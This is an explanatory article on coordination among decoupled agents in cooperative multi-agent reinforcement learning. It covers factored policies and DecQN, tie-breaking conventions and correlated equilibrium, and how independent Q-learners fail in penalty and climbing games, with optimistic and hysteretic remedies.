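# Coordination among decoupled agents through shared state observations

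## What does it mean to choose actions separately and still coordinate?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a controller acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Many such problems involve several controllers at once, as when a team of robots moves goods around a warehouse. A single robot can also have several controllers, one for each motor, and whether it walks or falls depends on what all the motors do together.

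*Decoupled agents* are controllers that each choose an action without seeing what the others are currently choosing. They can still coordinate if they all respond to the same information about the present situation, their *shared observation*. Seyde, Werner and colleagues (2022) tested this on simulated robots in *Solving Continuous Control via Q-Learning*. Their method, the Decoupled Q-Network (DecQN), treats each motor as an agent. It matched the leading methods of the time on robots with up to 38 motors, which surprised the researchers.

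### Two thrusters and one mass

Suppose a small mass slides on a flat plane. One thruster pushes it along the x-axis and another along the y-axis, and a separate agent controls each. At every time step, each agent picks a thrust of −1, 0 or +1. The aim is to bring the mass to a target and hold it there. The widely used control benchmarks in *dm_control* (Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues, 2020) include a task of this kind, and Seyde and colleagues used a similar mass, with the same three thrusts, to study coordination.

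The *state* describes the situation at one moment. Here it is four numbers, the mass's position and velocity on each axis. It includes velocity because a mass moving fast toward the target needs braking, while a mass at rest in the same spot needs a push. Each agent's thrust is its *action*, and the pair of thrusts, such as (+1, 0), is the *joint action*. Both agents receive the same *reward*, a single number that is 1 on every step the mass spends at the target and 0 on every other step. This shared reward makes the problem cooperative in the sense used in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026). A *policy* is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls this setup a Markov decision process when the agent observes the full state and the probabilities of the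 next state depend only on the current state and action.

Rewards that come later usually count for less. A *discount* factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward that lies *k* steps ahead by γ to the power *k*. Seyde and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37 percent of its weight. The *Q-value* of a joint action in a state is the expected sum of discounted rewards from taking that action now and following a given policy afterwards:

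$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k} r_{t+k} \;\middle|\; s_t=s,\ a_t=a\right]$$

Suppose a mass is at rest and the best pair of thrusts brings it to the target in ten steps, after which it stays there. The Q-value of that pair is 0.99¹⁰ / (1 − 0.99), or about 90.4. If both agents choose 0 instead, the mass doesn't move and the same plan starts one step later, so the Q-value is about 89.5, or one percent lower. A learner has to detect gaps of that size from noisy experience, which is part of why learning to control a body takes millions of steps.

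Q-learning is a standard way to estimate these numbers without knowing the physics. After each step, the algorithm compares its old estimate with the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state *s′*, and moves the estimate a fraction α of the way:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_{\text{old}}(s',b)\right)$$

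A learner that always took the action with the highest current estimate (the greedy action) might never discover a better one. Learners therefore usually use *epsilon-greedy* exploration, picking at random with probability ε and greedily otherwise. In their two-agent experiments, Seyde and colleagues set ε to 0.5. With three thrusts to draw from, a random pick is the greedy one a third of the time, so each agent makes its greedy choice on two steps in three. If the agents draw their random numbers separately, both make the greedy choice on only four steps in nine. Joint greedy choices become rarer as the team grows. At ε = 0.1, the setting for the robot benchmarks, 38 separately exploring agents would all choose greedily on roughly 7 percent of steps, so each agent would learn about its own action almost entirely from steps on which some other agent is taking a non-greedy action.

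### Why joint choice becomes expensive

For the two thrusters, a learner could store a Q-value for each of the nine joint actions and pick the action with the largest value. This gets harder with more actuators (motors, thrusters and similar devices), because each additional actuator with three options triples the number of joint actions. If every actuator keeps its own scores, each additional one adds only three scores to the total.

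| Simulated body | Actuators | Joint actions | Separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| Walker | 6 | 729 | 18 |
| Quadruped | 12 | 531,441 | 36 |
| Humanoid | 21 | about 10 billion | 63 |
| Dog | 38 | about 1.35 × 10¹⁸ | 114 |

A deep Q-network, or DQN, replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network that has one output for every joint action. In the network that Seyde and colleagues used, 500 units feed the output layer, so for the 21-actuator humanoid that layer alone would need about five trillion weights. Their ordinary DQN performed about as well as the decoupled version on small bodies but ran out of memory on large ones. The decoupled version's outputs grow only linearly with the number of actuators, which also leaves room for finer control. With 21 thrust levels for each of the dog's 38 actuators, it needs 798 outputs. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026)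 still includes the dog and the humanoid among its 103 test tasks.

DecQN assumes that the joint Q-value is the average of the actuators' separate scores, which the literature calls *utilities*. If each actuator picks its own highest-scoring option, their choices together form the joint action with the highest estimated value, without listing every combination. But 114 utilities cannot reproduce every possible pattern of 10¹⁸ joint values, and if a task's values fit the average badly, the estimates can mislead all 38 actuators together.

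### The factored policy

Separate choice has an exact definition in terms of probabilities. A *factored policy* is a joint policy that is a product of separate ones:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(a_i \mid s)$$

If, in some state, the x-agent chooses +1 with probability 0.8 and the y-agent independently chooses +1 with probability 0.5, the pair (+1, +1) has probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A joint policy is *factored* when the choices made at each instant are independent given the state, a property statisticians call *conditional independence*. Flavin and Sen (2026), in *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces*, apply this product to the motors or buttons of a single agent. Amato applies it to a team, with each agent's probabilities depending on what that agent has itself observed. *Imitation Learning with Concurrent Actions in 3D Games* (2018) explicitly makes this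 simplifying assumption for a game controller with *N* buttons. The model then needs *N* probabilities, where a full joint policy needs on the order of 2 to the power *N*, but it cannot represent any dependence between buttons that the state does not account for.

Actions that agents choose separately can still be correlated. Suppose the state takes only two values with equal chance: +1 if the target lies up and to the right of the mass, and −1 if it lies down and to the left. Both agents copy the state, so each fires +1 in the first case and −1 in the second. Someone who saw only the thrusts, and not the plane, would find that they always agree, with (+1, +1) half the time and (−1, −1) the other half.

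Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) uses the standard formula:

$$I = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 r(x,y)$$

Here *p* is the probability of a pair of values, and *r* is that probability divided by what it would be if the two variables were independent. Each matching pair has probability 1/2, compared with 1/4 for two independent coin flips, so the ratio is 2 and its base-2 logarithm is 1. Each pair therefore contributes half a bit, for a total of one bit. If the state is fixed at +1, both agents choose +1 with certainty. The pair's probability and the product of the separate probabilities are then both 1, so the logarithm is 0. The other state gives the same result, so the agents share no information once the state is known. The quantity computed with the state fixed is the conditional mutual information,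 which, as *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026) notes, is zero exactly when the two variables are independent given the third.

The example does not require deterministic agents. If each agent copies the state correctly nine times in ten and errs independently of the other, their thrusts match 82 percent of the time and have about 0.32 bits of mutual information, but their mutual information conditional on the state is still zero.

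Copying is the simplest form of this coordination, but a shared state also lets agents divide labour. Flavin and Sen built a small test called Contextual-Decoupler, in which the state specifies which of two agents is active and gives each a target action. The active agent earns 1 for playing its target and loses 1 for anything else, while the team loses 0.1 if the inactive agent plays anything but 0. Two separate policies that both read the state collect the full reward on every step without exchanging messages, with the active agent playing its target and the other playing 0.

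A factored policy cannot coordinate random choices that the state does not determine. *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search*, by Peshkin, Kim and colleagues, illustrates this with a meal in which one controller picks the drink and another the food. The best menu is vodka with pickles 10 percent of the time and milk with cereal the other 90. Separate controllers with those same frequencies serve milk with pickles 9 percent of the time and vodka with cereal another 9 percent. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026) shows that agents sampling independently must fall short of the intended policy by at least the dependence that remains between its actions once the agents' information is fixed. For the meal, that is about 0.47 bits. If a kitchen calendar marked one day in ten for vodka, both controllers could read it and choose separately without any loss.

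### What agents see, how they learn, and what earns the reward

Claims about decoupled agents often depend on three properties of a problem that are easy to confuse: what the agents can see, how they were trained, and what determines the reward. Each can change while the other two stay fixed.

In the thruster example, both agents see all four numbers. If the y-axis were hidden from the x-agent, it would see only the position and velocity on its own axis, although the physics and the reward would be unchanged. Flavin and Sen point out that a cooperative team whose members all observe the entire state is formally equivalent to one agent whose action has many parts, so methods developed for teams also apply to the motors of one robot. This equivalence does not hold when agents have only partial views.

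Training can pool information that the agents will not have when they act. Amato distinguishes methods by whether learning and acting are each central or separate. One controller might learn all nine Q-values and choose both thrusts. Alternatively, each agent might learn alone from its own thrusts and the common reward, in which case the other agent's changing behaviour is part of its environment. DecQN uses centralised training with decentralised execution, so the learning algorithm works with the whole team's actions and each agent then chooses its own. Training can affect which policy a team ends up with, but two teams with the same factored policy behave identically however they were trained.

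The reward in the point-mass task depends on the mass's position, which results from many thrusts, so an x-agent that pushes one step late loses a little time but can correct the error. Seyde and colleagues also tested a *penalty game* in which the reward depends on the thrusts themselves. Matching thrusts, (+1, +1) or (−1, −1), earn the highest reward, and opposite thrusts are penalized. A mismatch lowers the team's reward immediately, and no later thrust can undo that. *Action-level coordination* means matching simultaneous actions, and *state-level coordination* means getting their accumulated effect right. Seyde and colleagues concluded that the robot tasks in their study "do not require coordination at the action level". If they are right, the one thing a factored policy cannot do, which is match random choices within a single step, matters very little for a walking robot.

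## Is seeing the same state enough in principle?

If every agent sees the full state and all of them receive the same reward, some factored policy, in which each agent chooses its own action, achieves as much reward as any controller that picks all the actions at once. This setting is the multi-agent Markov decision process, which Boutilier (1996) proposed in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* as a general model for studying how agents with a common goal coordinate. Although a good factored policy exists, agents working out their own parts separately may not arrive at the same one, because a problem can have several best joint actions, and parts taken from different ones may not fit together.

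### Merging the agents and splitting them again

The model is an ordinary Markov decision process except that several agents supply the action and share one reward.

The argument begins by treating the agents as one controller that chooses the whole joint action. For the two thrusters, that controller has nine actions. This does not change the problem, because the physics depends only on the pair of thrusts and the agents maximise one shared reward.

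The standard theory of a single controller now applies. Let V*(s) be the largest expected discounted reward obtainable from state *s*. It satisfies the Bellman equation, in which *a* ranges over joint actions and *P* is the probability of each next state *s′*:

$$V^{*}(s)=\max_{a}\left(r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{*}(s')\right)$$

This equation has exactly one solution. If two guesses at V* differ by at most *d* in every state, applying the right-hand side to each gives results that differ by at most γ*d*, because γ multiplies the next state's value. Repeating this step therefore drives all guesses towards the same function. With γ at 0.99, the bound on their difference halves about every 69 rounds.

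The list of joint actions is finite, so in each state we can choose a joint action *f*(*s*) that attains the maximum value. A controller that randomises earns an average of the joint actions' values, which can't exceed the largest of them. A controller that always plays *f*(*s*) therefore earns V* from every state.

Finally, we can split the controller up again. The joint action *f*(*s*) has one component for each agent, and agent *i* sees *s*, so it can look up its own component and play it. The resulting joint policy is factored, because the probability 1 it puts on *f*(*s*) is the product of the agents' separate probabilities, each equal to 1. No joint policy, factored or not, can do better.

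The argument needs each assumption. If the y-agent could not see the mass's position on the x-axis, *f* might require different y-thrusts in two states that the y-agent can't tell apart, and the splitting would fail. If the agents had different rewards, there would be no single value to maximize. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives an example in which one joint action is worth 9 to the first agent and 0 to the second, while the other three are worth 0 to the first and 9 to the second, so no joint action is best for both.

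Garrido-Merchán states that when agents share a reward, the problem over joint actions has the same optimal value as the team's best joint policy, and a deterministic optimal policy exists that depends only on the current state. Finding that policy takes time polynomial in the number of states times the number of joint actions, but this bound helps little for a body like the simulated dog. Each of its 38 motors could store its own column of *f*, but computing *f* this way would mean comparing all of the dog's joint actions in every state.

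### When two joint actions are equally good

Two robots meet head-on in a corridor. Each can swerve to its own left or right, and both see the whole corridor. If both swerve left or both swerve right, they pass and the team earns 10. Otherwise they block each other and the team earns 0.

| | B swerves left | B swerves right |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves left** | 10 | 0 |
| **A swerves right** | 0 | 10 |

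There are two optimal deterministic policies, (left, left) and (right, right). Suppose both robots solve the problem correctly, but robot A picks the first policy and robot B picks the second. A goes left, B goes right, and the team earns nothing. If each robot tosses its own coin, they pass half the time and earn 5 on average. Larger teams do much worse. If 38 agents must all choose the same one of two options, independent coin tosses succeed about once in 137 billion attempts.

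A tie between optimal joint actions is a problem exactly when some combination of their individual actions is not optimal, as with (left, right) in the corridor. If the team instead earned 10 whenever B went left and 0 whenever B went right, whatever A did, the optimal joint actions would be (left, left) and (right, left), and every combination of their individual actions would also be optimal.

Garrido-Merchán notes this gap in a remark on the theorem. The merged problem preserves the team's value, but an arbitrarily chosen optimal policy need not factorise. A policy that plays (left, left) half the time and (right, right) the other half earns the full 10, but no two independent choices can reproduce it. According to the same remark, separate agents generally have no rule for selecting their own components unless they share a way of breaking ties or a random seed. Garrido-Merchán therefore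 calls the reduction exact when one controller issues the actions, but only an analogy when the agents choose for themselves.

Amato, by contrast, writes that a policy for the fully observable case "can be trivially decentralized". Both are right, because Amato is describing a team that trains centrally, where one solver computes *f* and gives each agent its component. An optimal factored policy always exists under full observation, since *f* is deterministic, but separate solvers have no way to settle on the same *f*.

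### Breaking ties without messages

The simplest remedy is a fixed ordering. The agents share a numbering of themselves and an order for each agent's actions, and they rank joint actions as a dictionary ranks words, by the first agent's action and then by the second's. Every agent finds all the optimal joint actions and plays its part of the one that comes first. In the corridor, left comes before right, so both robots choose (left, left). A rule of this kind is called a *convention*. It picks among equally good joint actions, and it works because every agent follows it.

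An ordering only helps agents that see the same tie, so agents that rely on learned values need the same estimates as well as the same convention. Suppose the robots have learned their values separately, so that A's estimates are 10.01 for (left, left) and 9.99 for (right, right), and B's are the other way round. Neither robot finds a tie, so neither uses the ordering. A goes left, B goes right, and they block each other.

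Other problems require the agents to do different things. Suppose two robots reach a doorway wide enough for one, and the team earns 10 only if one goes and the other waits. If both run the same deterministic program on the same observation, they always make the same choice and fail. If each flips a fair coin instead, they succeed half the time. The program needs something that distinguishes the robots, such as a serial number with the rule that the lower number goes first. It can also assign roles based on the state, for instance by sending the nearer robot through, but that fails when both are equally far from the door. The motors of a single body already have distinct roles, because each output of the control network drives a particular motor.

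Conventions can be settled one state at a time. Boutilier's 1996 paper concentrates on this decomposition, in which a designer imposes the conventions or the agents learn them. The decomposition works because tied joint actions have equal value by definition, so the choice among them in one state doesn't change the value of any other state, as long as the agents settle on the same one.

If the robots might fail to coordinate, the calculated values may be wrong. Boutilier's *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems* addresses this problem. Suppose the two robots make the trip repeatedly, with a discount of 0.9 from one trip to the next, and can avoid the corridor by a longer route that earns 7 each time. With a convention, the corridor is worth 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100. If the robots toss fresh coins on every trip, it is worth 50, while the longer route is worth 70. The merged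 calculation uses 100, so it sends the robots into the corridor even when they have no convention and would do better on the longer route.

Boutilier's proposal is to include the state of the coordination mechanism in the state of the problem. Suppose the robots toss coins until they first happen to pass, and from then on repeat whatever worked. One extra bit, recording whether they have passed yet, is enough to describe this mechanism. Once they have passed, the corridor is worth 100. Before that, its value *V* satisfies

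$$V = 0.5\,(10 + 0.9\times 100) + 0.5\,(0.9\,V)$$

which gives about 90.9. The robots should enter the corridor after all, and accept a few early failures as the price of a convention. They need no messages for this, because each can tell from the shared reward whether they passed.

### Signals that everyone sees

A third remedy uses an outside event. Suppose a lamp at the end of the corridor is on half the time, and both robots swerve right when it is on and left when it is off. They then always pass each other. The lamp works like the kitchen calendar in the vodka-and-pickles example. It can't raise the team's reward above 10, which the rule "always left" already earns, but it lets the robots vary their behaviour at random while still swerving the same way.

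Aumann (1974) introduced the formal treatment of such signals in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*. Forges and Ray (2024) set out the definition of *correlated equilibrium* in a review with the same main title. Chance first draws a "state of the world" with known probabilities. Each player has a *partition*, which groups together the states it cannot tell apart, and learns only which group contains the true state. It then chooses an action based on that group. The players' strategies form a correlated equilibrium if no player can raise its expected payoff by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs.

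An equivalent version replaces the outside event with a mediator, who draws a joint action with probability *p* and privately recommends to each player its own part. Obeying is an equilibrium if, for every player *i*, every recommended action *aᵢ* and every alternative *bᵢ*,

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_i,a_{-i})\,u_i(a_i,a_{-i}) \;\ge\; \sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_i,a_{-i})\,u_i(b_i,a_{-i})$$

where *a₋ᵢ* stands for the other players' actions and *uᵢ* is player *i*'s payoff. In the corridor, with probability one half on each way of passing, the left side is 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the right side is 0, so neither robot gains by disobeying.

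Partitions also show what goes wrong when a signal isn't fully public. Suppose B's camera sometimes fails and shows the lamp as off. When A sees the lamp on, it can't distinguish the state in which B's camera works from the state in which it has failed. If the camera works nine times in ten, A still does best to go right, because it expects 9 from right and 1 from left. The lamp rule is then a correlated equilibrium, but the robots pass only 95 percent of the time and earn 9.5 on average. They would do better if both ignored the lamp and always went left.

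Now suppose B's camera works only four times in ten. When the lamp is on, A expects 4 from going right and 6 from going left, so it goes left. When B's camera does work, both robots see the lamp on. If B follows the lamp, it goes right, and they block each other. They received the same signal, but A did not know that B had received it. If B knows about A's doubt, B should go left too, and the lamp no longer affects what either robot does.

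The doubt can also be one level higher. Someone may repair the camera and tell A, but if B doesn't know that A has heard, B still has reason to expect A to go left. A signal is *common knowledge* when everyone has it, everyone knows that everyone has it, and so on. Garrido-Merchán uses the related term *common information* for what all the agents' information has in common, and glosses it as "What everybody knows everybody knows". In Aumann's framework, the signal is fully public when the players' partitions coincide, because A can then rule out every state of the world in which B has received a different signal. The rule must also be common knowledge, because a lamp that means "right" to one robot and "left" to the other is worse than no lamp.

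Aumann's idea is best known for games in which the players want different things, where a partly private signal can be better than a public one. In one of his examples, which Forges and Ray work through, two players have three actions each, and the best Nash equilibrium (a set of independent strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone) gives each of them 14/3, or about 4.67. A device picks A, B or C with equal probability. The first player learns only whether it picked A, and the second only whether it picked C. With suitable strategies, the players get 7 and 2, 6 and 6, or 2 and 7, so each averages 5. If both players saw which letter the device picked, they would have to play a Nash equilibrium of the original game after each draw, and neither could average more than 14/3.

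A team with one shared reward doesn't need such secrecy. Under any signal, public or private, its expected reward is an average over joint actions, which can't exceed the reward of the best one. The signal only has to get the agents to agree on a joint action, and Garrido-Merchán describes how software agents can do this with a shared random seed. Before an episode, the system draws one number that every policy can read, and a table converts it into a joint action. The agents send no messages during play, but they all depend on the seed, so their policies can't run fully independently.

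### What the theorem leaves open

The argument for an optimal factored policy involves no learning. It assumes that the transition probabilities and rewards are known, and that someone can compute *f* and distribute it.

Agents that learn from experience have to reach agreement some other way. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, two agents each send one of two symbols and score 1 if the symbols match and 0 otherwise. One training run ends with both agents always sending the first symbol, and another ends with both always sending the second. Both runs achieve a perfect score, but an agent from the first run paired with an agent from the second scores 0 every time, although neither has made a mistake by the standards of its own training. Averaging the scores of many runs would not reveal the problem.

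Learners may also fail to reach an optimum. Every optimal joint policy in a shared-reward problem is a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that could gain by changing its policy alone would raise the whole team's reward. But some Nash equilibria are not optimal, so a team can get stuck where no single agent can raise the reward by changing alone. This can happen in the penalty game, which Claus and Boutilier made a standard test in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*. They examined Q-learning both in agents that ignore the others and in agents that estimate the value of joint actions and the others' strategies.

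## Why do separate learners settle on poor joint actions?

An agent that ignores its partner keeps one score for each of its actions. The score tracks the average reward that followed the action, which depends on what the partner was doing. An action that yields a high reward only when the partner matches it can therefore score lower than one that yields a mediocre reward whatever the partner does.

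Claus and Boutilier showed this with two matrix games. A matrix game has no states and lasts one step. Each agent picks an action, both receive the payoff in the corresponding cell, and the game starts again.

### The penalty game

With the thrusts −1, 0 and +1 as actions, the payoffs of the penalty game are:

| | B plays −1 | B plays 0 | B plays +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A plays −1** | 10 | 0 | *k* |
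| **A plays 0** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **A plays +1** | *k* | 0 | 10 |

The penalty *k* is zero or negative. Two of the three deterministic equilibria are the matching extremes, worth 10 each, and the third is the pair of zeros, worth 2.

Suppose B picks uniformly at random, as an agent roughly does at the start of learning. Either extreme action earns A an average of (10 + *k*)/3, and the middle action earns 2/3, so the middle is better when *k* is below −8. B's averages are the same, so both agents then move toward the middle action.

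The averages change once the agents have preferences. With ε at 0.5, an agent plays its greedy action two times in three and each of the others one time in six. If B's greedy action is +1, A's averages are

$$\text{score}(+1)=\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 10+\tfrac{1}{6}k,\qquad \text{score}(0)=\tfrac{1}{6}\cdot 2$$

so +1 stays best as long as *k* is above −38. If B's greedy action is the middle, A's middle action averages 4/3 and each extreme averages (10 + *k*)/6, so the middle stays best as long as *k* is below −2. For any penalty between −38 and −2, both habits sustain themselves, and the pair's history decides which one it has. Below −38, even a pair that has found the optimum will drift away from it.

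When agents explore less, a pair is more likely to keep playing whichever action it has settled on, whether an extreme or the middle. With ε at 0.1, a pair playing +1 stays there for any penalty above −278, but a pair playing the middle stays there even when *k* is 0. The usual practice of starting with random actions and gradually reducing exploration is therefore risky here. If *k* is below −8, the early averages favour the middle, and by the time the agents explore rarely enough to keep playing an extreme, they have stopped trying it.

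Claus and Boutilier found this pattern in simulation, and their agents reached the optimum less often as the penalty grew. Agents that estimated joint values did little better, because each still chose actions by averaging those values over what it expected its partner to do.

### The climbing game

| | B plays −1 | B plays 0 | B plays +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A plays −1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **A plays 0** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
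| **A plays +1** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The game isn't symmetric, since the 6 has a 0 opposite it, so the agents' averages against a random partner differ:

| Own action | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −6.33 | −6.33 |
| 0 | −5.67 | −7.67 |
| +1 | 1.67 | 3.67 |

Both agents choose +1 and earn 5. This isn't an equilibrium, because A could earn 6 by switching to 0. But with ε at 0.5, A averages 3.33 for +1 and only 0.17 for 0, because the team gets −30 when A plays 0 and B occasionally plays −1. Compared with +1, playing 0 earns A one point more when B plays its greedy +1, but 23 points less in total across B's two other actions. Switching therefore raises A's average only when B's greedy action is more than 23 times as likely as each alternative, which requires ε below 0.12. After A switches, B has a similar reason to move from +1 to 0, but only once ε falls below about 0.08.

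The pair's payoff thus climbs from 5 to 6 to 7 as exploration fades, and it stops there because an agent that tries action −1 alone gets −30. Claus and Boutilier observed this sequence in their simulations. They also proved that learners of this kind almost surely reach an equilibrium if their exploration decays suitably, but it need not be the best one. Reaching it can also take a long time, because each move depends on exploration, which is decreasing.

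The best cell, (−1, −1), is stable, but agents have difficulty reaching it from random play. A pair that started there would stay even with ε at 0.5, where action −1 averages 2.33 for each agent and the best alternative averages 0.83 for A and 1.83 for B.

### Five coordination problems

*Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) gives five reasons why learners that can't see each other's actions fail to coordinate.

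- **Pareto-selection:** several joint actions are optimal, but their parts don't mix, as with the two ways of passing in the corridor.
- **Non-stationarity:** the partner is learning too, so the reward for an unchanged action drifts. Garrido-Merchán notes that treating the other agents as part of the environment is exact only while they hold still.
- **Stochasticity:** the rewards themselves are random, and an agent can't tell bad luck from a partner's mistake.
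- **Alter-exploration:** one agent's random tries disturb what the others learn. If each of *n* agents explores with probability ε, at least one explores with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. In a simulated surface of 270 actuators that push an object about, Matignon and colleagues set ε to 0.0005, and on about one step in eight some actuator was still exploring.
- **Shadowed equilibria:** an equilibrium is *shadowed* when one agent's deviation from it can cost more than any single deviation from some other joint action. In the climbing game, leaving (−1, −1) or (0, 0) alone can bring −30, while leaving (+1, +1) alone never brings less than 0.

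The last two together make agents retreat to safe actions in both games. Researchers call this *relative overgeneralisation*. An agent judges an action by how well it does with many partner actions, rather than with the right one. In *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trace the term to Wiegand's 2004 work on evolutionary algorithms.

### Ignoring bad news

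If low rewards usually come from a partner's exploration, a learner can disregard them. Lauer and Riedmiller proposed this *optimistic* rule in 2000 under the name distributed Q-learning. Each agent scores an action by the highest reward that has ever followed it. In the climbing game, A's scores become 11, 7 and 5, B's become 11, 7 and 6, and both agents choose action −1.

In the penalty game, the two extremes tie at 10, so optimism alone doesn't tell the agents which to choose. Lauer and Riedmiller added a rule that an agent changes its policy only when some action scores strictly higher than its current one. If the agents play (−1, −1) before (+1, +1), both agents' records for −1 rise to 10 and both adopt it. When +1 later reaches 10 as well, neither switches, because the two actions are tied. Claus and Boutilier, whose agents had no such rule, found that purely optimistic exploration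 did poorly in the penalty game, while versions that also weighed the partner's likely action reached the optimum every time.

The optimistic rule provably finds an optimal policy when rewards and transitions are deterministic, but it goes wrong with random rewards because it cannot distinguish a reward that the agents can repeat by coordinating from one that they got by luck. Kapetanakis and Kudenko changed one cell of the climbing game so that (0, 0) gives 14 or 0 with equal chance. The average is still 7, but an optimistic learner remembers the 14, ranks it above the 11 and settles on the action that averages 7.

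*Hysteretic* learning, which Matignon and colleagues introduced in 2007, is a compromise. The agent moves its score quickly after good news and slowly after bad news:

$$Q \leftarrow \begin{cases} Q+\alpha\,(r-Q) & \text{if } r\ge Q\\ Q+\beta\,(r-Q) & \text{if } r<Q\end{cases}\qquad \alpha>\beta$$

With α at 0.1 and β at 0.01, values the group used in several tests, each score settles where its quick rises and slow falls balance. Against a random partner in the climbing game, A's scores for −1, 0 and +1 settle near 6.7, 4.8 and 4.2, and B's near 6.7, 3.3 and 5.4. Both agents therefore prefer −1, which plain averaging ranked last for A and second for B. If the payoff for (0, 0) is random, A's score for 0 rises to about 6.1, close to its score for −1.

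*Lenient* learning, introduced by Panait, Sullivan and Luke, varies an agent's optimism over time. When the agent has seldom tried an action, it ignores most low rewards, since its partner is probably still exploring. It ignores fewer of them as it repeats the action. The method is hard to tune because the leniency schedule has to fit the exploration schedule.

Matignon and colleagues compared several rules over 500 trials per game, with settings tuned for each. They included their own rule, recursive FMQ, but not lenient learning, partly because it was hard to tune. Recursive FMQ tracks how often an action yields its best recorded reward, and leans towards the optimistic score when this happens often and towards the average when it is rare. The table gives the percentage of trials that ended on the optimal joint action.

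| Learning rule | Penalty game, *k* = −100 | Climbing game | Climbing, (0, 0) random | Climbing, all cells random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 97 | 16 | not tested | not tested |
| Optimistic | 100 | 100 | 7 | not tested |
| Hysteretic | 100 | 100 | 82 | 0 |
| Recursive FMQ | 100 | 100 | 100 | 58 |

The 97 percent for ordinary Q-learning depends on the exploration schedule, so it doesn't refute the averaging argument, even though a penalty of −100 is far below −8. The agents used softmax exploration, which tries low-scoring actions less often, to a degree set by a "temperature" that falls over time. The thresholds of −38 and −2 assume uniform exploration. About 97 percent of trials succeeded when the temperature was multiplied by 0.997 each round, 62 percent with 0.99, and none with 0.9. A designer who already knows the best joint action can find a schedule that reaches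 it, but this is little help on a new problem, where the best joint action is unknown.

Optimism also hurts performance in larger tasks. Matignon and colleagues tested two predators that had to catch a randomly moving prey together. The predators received a reward of 10 for a capture and lost 50 for colliding or attacking without support. After training, optimistic pairs made about 25 captures per trial and hysteretic pairs about 40. Over the last 1,000 trials, optimistic pairs received 6,109 penalties and hysteretic pairs 3,333.

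Seyde and colleagues found that DecQN often settled on (0, 0) in the climbing game. Optimistic updates fixed that, but they could impede learning when the reward depended on reaching particular states. If each agent used plain averages and explored separately with ε at 0.5, the pair would not stay at (0, 0), so other parts of DecQN's training, perhaps its replay of stored experience, presumably contribute to this result.

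### Recent attempts

The problem is still open, and *QSIM* (2026) uses the climbing game to test whether a new algorithm can escape a local optimum. Zhang and colleagues recently treated optimism as a matter of degree. They replace the average over a partner's actions with an exponentially weighted one, in which a single parameter controls how strongly high outcomes count. When the parameter is near zero, the result is close to the ordinary average. On a small grid where a safe corner competes with a better but riskier cell, ordinary learners mostly ended in the corner and the optimistic ones in the better cell. The gain was slight when two agents had to balance a ball on a table. The best optimistic setting scored 169.2, hysteretic learning 167.9 and ordinary Q-learning 167.1, with standard deviations between 1.6 and 4.1 over ten runs. Their step-by-step learning rule also assumes deterministic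 transitions, so it doesn't remove optimistic learning's old weakness when transitions are random.

*Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses optimism only to choose which actions to explore. Each agent has one network that estimates ordinary expected returns and supplies the greedy action. A second network learns mainly from returns that exceed its current estimate, so it tracks the best return each action has achieved. With probability ε, the agent samples its action according to the second network's scores instead of uniformly.

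The climbing game shows why this helps. If B's exploratory choices followed a softmax over its best-case scores of 11, 7 and 6, B would pick action −1 about 98 percent of the time. A's average for action −1 against an exploring partner would then be about 10.2 instead of −6.33. The average would still be accurate, but B's exploration would barely lower it.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a matrix game in which one cell gives a reward of 8, the other cells in its row and column give −12, and the rest give 0. QMIX, a standard method that combines the agents' scores into a team value, estimated the best cell's reward at −7.76 on its own and 7.8 with optimistic exploration. In a predator game, a capture earned a reward of 10 and needed at least two predators, and a lone attempt brought a penalty of 2 or 4. Plain QMIX learned to do nothing, so its return was zero. The optimistic versions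 reached the highest final returns at both penalties. When the penalty was 4, QMIX also ended at zero with uniform exploration, with noise added to its scores, and with a bonus for surprising outcomes, which suggests that more exploration doesn't help unless it is directed towards good joint actions. On six combat maps from the game StarCraft II, optimistic QMIX won at least as often as the other methods.

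The matrix games all had fixed rewards, though. If (0, 0) gave a reward of either 14 or 0, the second network's estimate would move toward 14, and agents that explored action 0 together would make action 0's average reward look good. Keeping optimism out of the main estimates limits the harm from a lucky reward, but probably doesn't eliminate it.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define the self-sustaining habits in general terms. A joint action is a *stable point* if, once it is the team's greedy choice, it remains so as training continues. They show that several well-known methods have stable points that aren't optimal, or can lose the optimum after finding it. They argue that making the optimum the only stable point is nearly infeasible in one pass, so their method works in rounds.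 After each round, it subtracts the payoff the team has already secured and replaces any negative result with zero.

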